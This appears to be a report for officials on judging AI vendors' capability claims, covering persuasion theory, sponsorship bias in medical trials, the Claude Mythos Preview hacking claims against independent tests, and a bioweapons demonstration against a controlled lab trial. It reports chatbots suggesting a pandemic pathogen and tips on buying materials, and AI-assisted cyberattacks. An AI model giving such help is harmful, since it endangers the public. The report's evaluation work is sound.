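Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a lobbyist who pays for a study to influence a politician. The politician adjusts policy gradually as her beliefs change, rather than switching at a threshold. In that case, the lobbyist does best with either a completely revealing study or none at all. In practice, industry-funded studies often favour the industry. To explain this, they suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, or that lobbyists may be able to distort the results afterwards, though they acknowledge that real motives may differ from those in their example.

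### Choosing where to run the test

Unlike the prosecutor, who knew no more than the judge about any defendant, a vendor usually knows more than its audience because it has tried its system on many targets. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, studied researchers who use such private knowledge to get a treatment approved.

In their model, a treatment may work in Milan, in Copenhagen, in both or in neither. The researcher secretly learns whether it works in one of the cities. If it does, the trial takes place there; otherwise it takes place in the other city. An evaluator sees how one treated patient fares, which depends partly on the treatment and partly on the patient's own health. She then judges the average effect across both cities, on a scale where 1 means the treatment works in both.

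Suppose every unknown is an even chance. If the researcher picked the city at random, the evaluator would estimate the average effect at 0.75 after the best possible result and 0.25 after the worst. If she knows that the researcher used inside knowledge to pick the city, her estimate after the best result falls to 0.67. The worst result becomes stronger evidence, and her estimate falls to 0, because a researcher who could avoid a bad city and still got that result must have had no good city to choose.

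The selection helps an evaluator who is already inclined to approve, because a failure is now decisive, but it hurts a demanding evaluator, because a success convinces her less. If she requires an estimate of 0.70, no result can satisfy her, and the researcher loses too. Both would gain if the researcher could prove that the city was chosen at random.

The replica of Equifax's network in Anthropic's July 2025 demonstration was a favourable target, since every model tested with the toolkit had at least partial success on it. A failure there would therefore have been strong evidence that a model was weak. Officials should likewise take it seriously when a system fails on a target the vendor chose, unless the vendor wanted it to fail.

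Another kind of selection can help a demanding evaluator. Suppose the researcher secretly gives the treatment to the healthier of two patients. In the model, a patient can reach the best result only if the treatment works, so that result still supports an estimate of 0.75. A treatment that works also now produces that result more often. The middling result becomes weaker evidence, because good health alone could explain it.

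An AI vendor could do something similar by having its best hacker run the demonstration. A success would still show that the AI contributed if no hacker could do the task unaided, but it would show very little if a good hacker could manage alone. In the model, adding an untreated patient for comparison helps the evaluator when the researcher selects patients this way, though it would tell her nothing new in an honest trial. A baseline without the AI is therefore most useful when the vendor has chosen the operator.

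Di Tillio and colleagues also consider a researcher who runs the trial in both cities and reports only the better result. This is the 20-attempt example with two attempts instead of 20. In the even-chance case, the better result is worth 0.71, and a demanding evaluator again tends to lose.

All these results assume that the evaluator knows what the researcher is doing and corrects for it exactly. Degan, Li and Xie (2019) tested a game of this kind in a laboratory, in a paper called *Persuasion Bias in Science* after the work it tests. Participants playing the researcher behaved as the theory predicts, but those playing the evaluator departed from it significantly. The researcher always gained from being able to manipulate, whereas in theory the evaluator's suspicion should sometimes make manipulation backfire. Officials who correct by instinct may well get it wrong too.

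### Admissions and warnings

People tend to trust a statement that harms the person making it, and we can use the likelihood ratio to work out when they should. Suppose a security firm admits that its product missed an attack during a trial. The firm would have had almost no reason to say this if the product had caught the attack. The probability of a false admission, which is the ratio's denominator, is therefore tiny, and the ratio is large.

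A firm's admission deserves extra weight only if the firm stands to lose something by being believed and could realistically have kept quiet. It loses little by admitting facts that reporters are about to publish or that it has already published itself.

An admission can also be part of the sales pitch. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car salesman who tells certain buyers that a car is wrong for them. He loses those sales, but the remaining customers trust him more and will pay more. A presenter who volunteers a small limitation early in a demonstration may gain in the same way. The limitation is probably true, but it should not make the official much more confident in the presenter's other claims.

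A vendor's warning about its own product is harder to interpret when the danger is also a selling point. In one hypothetical case, a vendor can only lose by warning that its model is dangerous. It would issue the warning 50 percent of the time if the danger were real and 2 percent of the time if it were not, so the warning is 25 times as likely if the danger is real. In a second case, the warning also advertises the model's power. The vendor would issue it 60 percent of the time if the danger were real and 30 percent of the time if it were not, so the warning is only twice as likely if the danger is real. An official who put the probability of danger at 20 percent before the warning should raise it to 86 percent in the first case and 33 percent in the second.

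The second warning is weaker evidence because the official would often have heard it anyway, though it may be just as true and sincere.

It often helps to weigh each claim in a warning separately. The same announcement might say "our model finds flaws that experts have missed" and "our staff took two weeks to notice what the model was doing". The second claim deserves more weight because, unlike the first, it would hardly help the company sell the model.

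Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence of its beliefs than its statements are. OpenAI's hold on some of its largest training runs is a better sign that it took Astra's danger seriously than the "critical" rating was, because the hold delayed its work. The company could still have been mistaken about the danger.

### What sponsorship does to medical trials

Medical studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer favour the product more often than other studies do. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compare company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).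 The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment), so poor technique did not explain the difference. But their conclusions matched their results less often. An official without technical training can look for that kind of mismatch by comparing what a presenter showed with what the presenter said it meant.

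Some of the bias may come from the choice of question. Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, examined 319 trials that compared one active treatment with another. About 82 percent of the company-funded trials favoured the newer treatment, against 63 percent of the rest. The odds ratio, adjusted for the trials' size and design, was 2.8. Odds ratios exaggerate differences between common events, so it is easier to compare these results with Cochrane's by dividing 82 by 63, which gives 1.3, close to what Cochrane found.

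Many of these trials tested only whether the new treatment was about as good as the old one, or at least not much worse. Of the 57 company-funded trials of this kind, 55 had favourable results. A favourable result is weak evidence about a treatment when nearly every trial of that type produces one. Only three of the 319 trials had two rival companies as joint sponsors, each with its own drug at stake.

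The pattern seems to have lasted. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports results that favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by companies and in 80 percent of trials with mixed funding.

Flacco and colleagues offer several explanations and say nobody can yet tell how much each contributes. Companies may run better trials, or pay only for trials of drugs they already expect to succeed, and neither would be a reason to distrust a favourable result. They may also choose weak comparisons or leave bad results unpublished, which would be strong reasons for distrust.

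For this reason an official cannot use 1.27 as a discount. Suppose that half of all drugs work, and that independent trials give favourable results for 70 percent of those that work and 20 percent of those that don't. A favourable result then has a likelihood ratio of 3.5, and 45 percent of trials are favourable. If sponsorship raised that share by 27 percent, to 57 percent, the likelihood ratio would still be 3.5 if both rates rose in proportion, but would fall to 1.6 if all the extra favourable results came from drugs that don't work.

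The medical figures are an even worse guide to the size of the bias in AI demonstrations. They come from studies that followed a protocol and usually reported on a whole group of patients, and companies had publicly registered 86 percent of the head-to-head trials they funded. A vendor giving a demonstration can pick a single run to show, so the distortion could easily be much larger than anything in the medical reviews.

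Its direction is also less certain. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to look good, while an AI company's interests can run either way. Even in medicine the usual pattern can reverse. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared early studies of these cholesterol drugs, done before trials in people, and those without company funding reported larger effects. Only 15 of the 49 studies had any company funding, so the comparison is weak, but it is a reason not to assume that company-funded results are always more favourable.

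The lesson about choosing the question applies to AI demonstrations better than the numbers do. A vendor that offers to show its safeguards are "in line with the rest of the industry" has picked a test much like the one that 55 of those 57 trials passed. An official can instead ask how often the safeguards fail and suggest that a competitor choose the attacks.

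## Checking a hacking claim against independent tests: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model to the public, because it had no safeguards strong enough to block the model's most dangerous hacking. Five weeks later, it showed the model to House members. Eight months have passed and outside bodies have since tested the model, so officials can compare Anthropic's claim with what followed, which they can do for few vendor claims.

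### The April announcement

To use an unknown software flaw, an attacker has to find it and then exploit it, which means working out how to break in or do damage with it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now beat "all but the most skilled humans" at both tasks. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human steering. Anthropic added that other models would soon have the same abilities, possibly used by less careful people, and that the damage could be severe.

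Anthropic described a few flaws that developers had already fixed, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. It could not safely describe the unfixed ones, so for many of them it published a hash, a short code computed from the text of a finding. When Anthropic later releases the text, anyone can recompute the code to check that the text hasn't changed. This stops a vendor from inventing findings afterwards, but readers can't tell from a hash whether the finding is serious, trivial or mistaken.

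Anthropic gave the model only to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to the programme, called Project Glasswing. Anthropic lost some sales by restricting access, which makes its warning more credible. But it gave up less than it appeared to, because participants would pay for the model once the credits ran out and the restriction brought publicity. The restriction also kept most outsiders from checking Anthropic's claim about the model's hacking ability.

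### The demonstration to the House committee

Anthropic gave the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration behind closed doors on 13 May. According to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*, the committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, could not attend, and neither could Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, who lead the cybersecurity subcommittee for the two parties. Three of the members with most responsibility for the subject therefore had to rely on other people's accounts, which can easily leave out the conditions of a test.

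A committee aide said members saw how AI "can identify and reason through software vulnerabilities". The aide concluded that federal agencies urgently needed such models, based on the hope that they would find and patch flaws before an adversary used them.

A demonstration can support the first step towards that conclusion, which is that the model finds real flaws. The conclusion also requires that agencies would find more with Mythos than with the models they could already buy, that they could fix what they found, and that they could use the model safely. Neither attendee who spoke to reporters described any evidence on these last three points. Nine days later Anthropic itself reported that the hard part was now verifying and patching flaws rather than finding them. An agency that got the model but no additional engineers might therefore have ended up with a longer list of unfixed flaws.

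The aide said only that the demonstration had "reinforced" the urgency, so the committee may already have held this view, and there were decent reasons for it. Government Executive reported that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, while CISA, which helps defend civilian agencies, reportedly lacked full access. An official could think that arrangement unwise without seeing the model run. The Defense Department had also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted some military uses of its models, and members asked about the dispute.

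The second attendee recalled the discussion as mostly about keeping America's lead in computing power, a subject legislators learn nothing about by watching a model find a software flaw.

### What the British institute tested

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had published its own results before the demonstration, so members could have read them beforehand. For *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI tested the model on two kinds of task.

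In the first kind, called capture the flag, the tester hides a piece of text in a computer system and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Success means retrieving the text, so no one has to judge the quality of an answer. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The second kind of test used a cyber range, a test network that a model can attack safely. AISI's range simulates a company network, and a full attack takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking complete control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

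AISI reported all ten attempts, which removes the problem of hidden failures discussed in the previous section. But with so few attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so 30 percent is only a rough estimate. The average number of steps is more informative because it also draws on the failed attempts.

The model started with access to a network that nobody was defending, and it was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had got it inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences. Of the six claims in the earlier table, AISI established the rate for this range and left open whether the attack would work on a defended target.

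Other conditions may have made the model look weaker than it was. AISI limited how much text the model could process in each attempt, and performance was still improving at the limit. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second range, built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers. Its failure was therefore poor evidence about whether it could attack industrial systems.

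AISI then received a newer version, which finished the company range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The rise from three successes to six on the company range could easily be luck. The industrial result is more convincing, because no model had completed that range before.

Anthropic had given its partners the newer version in April. AISI's first results had therefore understated the capabilities of the model the claim was about, and anyone who treated them as final would have been too sceptical. A tester can examine only what the company provides, which is one reason control over access matters when judging an evaluator.

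### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Two months after the announcement, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It assessed finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them separately, and reached a different conclusion about each.

For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen tests into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. In April, the model performed about as well as the trend had predicted for November, which put it about seven months ahead, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Even the low end of the interval for Mythos Preview is ahead of the trend, but the difference between 3 and 13 months might matter a good deal to a legislator planning a response.

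Epoch says much of the jump came from four sets of tests. AISI made one, the cyber ranges. Anthropic made another and, by its own account, supported the development of the other two. Epoch's index is therefore less independent of the vendor than it first appears, and AISI's results deserve more weight than the rest. Anthropic's involvement does not make the other three sets unfair, and other companies' models were tested on them too.

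The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch counted the serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview. In April the count was 142 percent above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262 percent above, which seems to strongly support the claim.

But Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of extra searching, and OpenAI was funding a similar programme. People who search harder find more flaws with almost any tool. The same spending on an older model might have produced much of the same rise. To separate the effect of the new model from that of the extra searching, someone would have to run both models on the same code with the same budget.

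Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, came closest to doing this. It found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. But the two versions contained different code, and Anthropic's account of the result does not state how much effort Mozilla spent on each.

The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for moving data across the internet, had a much more modest result. Mythos Preview produced five reports on curl, and only one described a real security flaw, of low severity. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer, saw "no evidence" that it worked better than the tools people had used on curl before.

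Curl was an unusually hard test because experts had audited it heavily and other AI tools had already scanned it. The result suggests that Mythos Preview adds little where earlier models have already searched. It is weaker evidence about the many programs that nobody had examined with AI, where either Mythos or an older model might find a great deal. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was perhaps as good as an elite human researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good. It thought the new model's main advantage might be fewer false alarms, which would save people a lot of checking.

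### The sceptics and the trend

The security startup AISLE, one of the claim's critics, reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview was not the only model able to recognise such flaws. But recognising a flaw someone else has found is easier than finding it in a large program, so the result does not show that the small models would have found these flaws unaided.

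The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. Epoch's review partly supports him, since it could not establish a large advance in finding flaws, but it contradicts the broader claim that Mythos was no better at exploiting them.

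In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus bet that the model was "probably not as bad as they say", though he acknowledged that he had not used it. He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who wanted to know what part people had played and under what conditions the model had found the flaws. AISI has since answered those questions for its own tests. Marcus still praised Anthropic for holding the model back, and argued that, without government oversight, the public depended on each company's chief executive to do the same.

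Yann LeCun complained about an earlier Anthropic report, saying the company exploits fear of cyberattacks to get open models regulated. If he is right about Anthropic's motive, officials should give the company's own statements less weight, but that would not change the number of steps AISI's testers counted.

Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that no catastrophe had followed its launch. Epoch found two reasons for the apparent tie. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and on some tests both models scored so close to the maximum that a better model could not have scored much higher. The lack of a catastrophe is also weak evidence, because attackers need time to adopt new tools and defenders were fixing flaws in the meantime.

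Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group whose six members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He disagreed with Anthropic's account of a leap, telling Ogles's subcommittee on 4 June that the new models' abilities followed a long-standing trend and were not a sudden jump (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

Meserole's main figures came from a test of general programming, which does not measure hacking. Researchers had predicted in early 2025 that the best score would reach 87 percent by early 2026. Meserole said the leading models scored about 80 at the start of 2026, and Mythos later scored 93. By his figures, the best score went from about seven points below the forecast to six points above it within months. The test could not have shown a much larger jump, because its maximum score is 100.

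AISI's later work is more relevant. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both went well beyond that trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

Meserole had better support for his claim about finding flaws. He traced a steady rise from a single flaw that an AI system found in 2024 to about 20 that Google reported in August 2025, and Epoch also thought earlier models were good at this. His testimony and Epoch's review so conflict less than their headlines suggest. He said the Forum does not lobby, but he urged Congress to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones. Companies that already take part in those channels would probably welcome that advice, which is easier to give if nothing unexpected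 has happened.

### What Project Glasswing produced

Anthropic has published running totals from its search for flaws in open-source software. Openwall (2026), a security project, recorded the number of flaws reported and patched in May. The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026) and include flaws that other Claude models found.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
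| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and judged 94 percent of them real. That is strong evidence that the models were not mostly raising false alarms. But Anthropic hired the firms. They had reviewed only about a sixth of the total, and Anthropic sends them the most serious-looking findings first, so the rate among the rest could be lower. The 94 percent also includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers may never fix.

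Schneier found it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had been patched. Anthropic explained in its May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that human reviewers and maintainers could not keep up, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. This is believable, since many maintainers are volunteers. The low patching rate does not show whether the flaws are serious, because an unpatched flaw may be real and waiting in a queue, or too minor to bother with.

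The severity ratings are a bigger problem for the claim. Patrick Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Some of this gap would appear even if Claude's ratings were right on average, because Anthropic prioritizes the flaws Claude rates highest, which are the ones it is most likely to have overrated. Officials who hear a claim of "thousands of critical flaws" should still ask who rated them.

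Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger listed only 202. He works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, so he has a stake too, but anyone could compare the two numbers. He still described AI tools as very useful for finding flaws.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

The predicted harm did not appear for months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents to come, but experts had still not seen exploitation increase in proportion to the number of flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026).

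Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were not exploiting any new weaknesses. They were combining automated tools designed for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. This let them attack faster, more persistently, on a larger scale and for less money.

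On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement around the world since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the bureau did not identify the agencies or the attackers. CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) adds that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and that the FBI did not give a count of incidents.

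These attacks confirm that AI is making hacking worse, but they are much weaker evidence for Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview. Anthropic warned about models that find and exploit previously unknown flaws, while the British attacks used familiar weaknesses and mostly did not need a model that capable. They would probably have happened even if Mythos Preview had been an ordinary model.

They fit better with the argument in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, which the think tank CSIS published in the spring. It held that the urgent problem was AI making existing methods faster and cheaper, and that defenders who fixated on newly discovered flaws risked "preparing for the wrong fight". It was right about that, but it also called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational", which looked dated by November, when tools were automating most of an attack. The House wargame about "Mythos-level" AI took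 place between the two, in July.

The autumn attacks are also relevant to the aide's conclusion in May. If attackers mostly get in through known weaknesses, an agency may gain more from patching promptly than from a model that finds new flaws. That could change quickly. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models solved AISI's hardest range. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), AISI had not planted a flaw in that range for the models to find.

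### How each part of the claim stood in December 2026

| Part of the claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws | Confirmed | AISI saw the first full completions of its ranges, and Epoch AI put the model about seven months ahead of trend, but the ranges had no defenders |
| It was much better at finding flaws | Unresolved | More flaws came to light, but spending rose at the same time, and the curl result was modest |
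| It had found thousands of serious flaws | Partly confirmed | Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 as high or critical by May, and thousands of all severities by November; nobody outside has checked the partners' larger totals |
| The flaws included some in every major operating system and browser | Partly confirmed | Public records include Linux and Firefox, but Anthropic's ledger covers only open-source software |
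| It could surpass all but the most skilled humans | Partly confirmed | Mozilla rated it level with elite researchers, but AISI compared it with estimates of human working time, not with people in a direct contest |
| It worked without human steering | Partly confirmed | It attacked networks by itself after testers had told it to and given it access |
| Other models would soon have similar abilities | Confirmed | GPT-5.5 completed the company range in 3 of 10 attempts, as Mythos Preview had in its first test |
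| The damage could be severe | Unresolved | Attacks rose in the autumn, but mainly through known weaknesses, and the official warnings gave no measure of the damage |

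## Checking a biological-weapons demonstration against a controlled trial

In April 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a box of a dozen test tubes into a government building beside the White House. The tubes held ingredients that "if assembled correctly" could have caused a pandemic, and an AI chatbot had given him the recipe, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). The demonstration did not show whether AI could help an ordinary person assemble the ingredients, and nobody published a large laboratory test of that question until February 2026.

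### The briefing and the people behind it

Casagrande was executive chair of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy whose clients included AI companies. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, submitted to a Senate forum that December, Casagrande (2023) wrote that Anthropic had approached the firm to probe its models for dangerous knowledge. Gryphon's work with developers began in February, two months before the briefing, and grew to include writing tests and biosecurity policies. The firm therefore stood to gain work if people took the danger seriously.

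The chemistry blog Chemjobber (2024), in *Biological weapons from AI?*, quotes more of the Bloomberg report. Anthropic let Casagrande brief the government freely. Its model, Claude, had suggested the pathogen and given tips on buying the materials, and Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, had bought the DNA. A company that wanted only good news about its product would have kept these findings private, although officials also heard in the briefing that Anthropic's model was powerful.

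Published accounts disagree about which chatbot was used in the demonstration. Dance writes in the New York Times article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Esvelt asked OpenAI's ChatGPT for help, packed the tubes himself and gave them to a colleague to take to the meeting. Esvelt has consulted for both companies. He and Casagrande may have used both chatbots, or one account may be wrong.

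Bloomberg's podcast episode *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* calls the briefing a stunt that alarmed White House officials and alerted them to the danger. Its effect on policy is harder to establish. Later that year, President Biden signed an executive order that called for evaluations of whether AI could make it easier to develop biological and other weapons (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026). The timing is consistent with the briefing having influenced the order, but officials had other reasons to worry. For example, chatbots in an MIT classroom exercise had suggested possible pandemic pathogens within an hour. Whatever prompted the order, asking for evaluations was sensible because the demonstration had not settled whether AI made such weapons easier to develop.

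### What the test tubes could show

The box was good evidence that a chatbot could help an expert choose a dangerous pathogen and list what was needed to make it. This is the weakest of the claims ranked earlier, that something can happen once.

Casagrande knew what to ask and could recognise a bad answer. Anthropic reported that the experts who tested Claude for it that year spent more than 150 hours on the work and used a special interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools on Claude's public versions. An MIT professor bought the DNA, and a supplier might treat a professor's order differently from a stranger's. Nobody assembled the materials, which were not infectious without skilled laboratory work.

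The demonstration did not require a beginner to do anything, so Casagrande could have filled the same box whether or not a chatbot would enable a beginner to make a virus. The likelihood ratio for the claim that a chatbot would do so is therefore close to one. The demonstration also had no baseline, and an expert with a search engine or a good library might have come up with the same ingredients.

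Hiebert (2025), in *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon*, wrote that the box "confirmed that anyone with an internet connection" could now conceivably create a weapon of mass destruction. Chemjobber's author thought Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak. That goes too far the other way, since made-to-order DNA is much closer to a virus than a steak is, and Chan and colleagues treat its sale as a critical point for stopping misuse. But the blogger was right that a test tube can easily mislead non-scientists, who cannot judge how much work remains.

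Casagrande's statement to the Senate forum contained better evidence than the box. Gryphon had asked the models several dozen questions, each at least ten times. The models often made mistakes but answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time. He also told senators that nobody had yet run a large enough comparison to establish how much AI would help an attacker, and called this a major shortcoming of the work so far. He was right, though his firm had little to lose by admitting it, since it could be hired to help run such a comparison.

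Small comparisons had begun by then. Casagrande described an exercise by the research organisation RAND, with Gryphon's help, in which teams planned a biological attack on paper. Teams with AI did significantly better on the operational side of the plan but not on the science. According to Chan and colleagues, RAND's published exercise, which seems to be the same project, found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported "at most a mild uplift" from GPT-4 in a test with 100 experts and students. These studies had baselines, but participants only had to produce written work.

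### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized laboratory trial run by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology requests switched off.

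From June to August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They worked alone, without instructions, on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody made anything dangerous.

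The researchers registered their main measure of success before the trial started, and the staff who scored the samples did not know which group each sample came from. These steps removed most of the freedom a presenter has to pick a successful run. The researchers did lower the passing mark for virus production after the laboratory work had ended, but they did so before they knew who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour one side.

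Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The comparison is imprecise because so few people succeeded. The 95 percent confidence interval ranges from AI users being about a quarter as likely to succeed as those without AI to being 2.6 times as likely.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells. In that task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap in success rates at least that large in AI's favour about 6 percent of the time. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7 against 62.5 percent, and chance would produce it less often. But the researchers compared several tasks without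 adjusting for the number of comparisons, which weakens the evidence from any single encouraging result.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical similar task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the chance that AI helped at all at about 86 percent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered. They also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, more of the AI group than the control group had completed the step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that AI probably had no large effect but showed signs of modest help.

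### Why the internet group mattered

If Active Site had left out the internet-only group and invited legislators to watch the rest, the demonstration would have been remarkable and entirely accurate. They would have seen 53 of 77 beginners learn to grow human cells in a laboratory without a teacher, using only AI models and the internet.

However, the internet group succeeded 55 percent of the time, so about 43 of those 53 people would probably have succeeded without AI. The chatbots may have made the difference for the other ten. A legislator who saw only the AI group could not have known how many of the 53 needed AI to succeed.

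Five beginners in the internet group completed all the core tasks in eight weeks without AI. They had a laboratory, materials and separate tasks, which an attacker working alone would not have, but their results still put the baseline for measuring AI's contribution above zero.

### How little a null result can rule out

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90 percent power, assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, and at the observed success rate the trial had about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73 percent to detect a tripling.

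Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that AI doubles a beginner's odds and that it makes no difference. A trial like this one would find no effect 64 percent of the time if AI doubles the odds, and about 95 percent of the time if AI makes no difference. The likelihood ratio is 0.64/0.95, or 0.67, so after a null result the official's probability of a doubling should fall only from 50 percent to 40 percent. If the official were instead weighing a tripling against no difference, the probability of a tripling should fall from 50 percent to 22 percent.

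The actual results are somewhat stronger evidence against a large effect than this, because the AI group did slightly worse on the core tasks. Still, the trial did not prove that AI gives beginners no help, and saying it did is about as bad a misreading as Hiebert's misreading of the box.

### What the forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, report median forecasts of 12 percent success for the internet group and 27 percent for the AI group. The internet group had only five successes, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 percent, and the 12 percent forecast could easily have been right. The forecast for the AI group was much too far above the actual result for chance to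 explain the gap.

The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, predicting a success rate of 8 percent without AI and 16 percent with it. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent, but they expected AI to raise the rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The virologists seem mainly to have underestimated how hard laboratory work is for a beginner, which may be difficult to remember after years of doing it. These groups are small, so the differences between them are uncertain.

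The forecasters had reasons to expect more from AI. OpenAI's o3 model had recently beaten 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which tests AI systems. Experts were also willing to use such tests to estimate real danger. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study from July 2025, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if models reached several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

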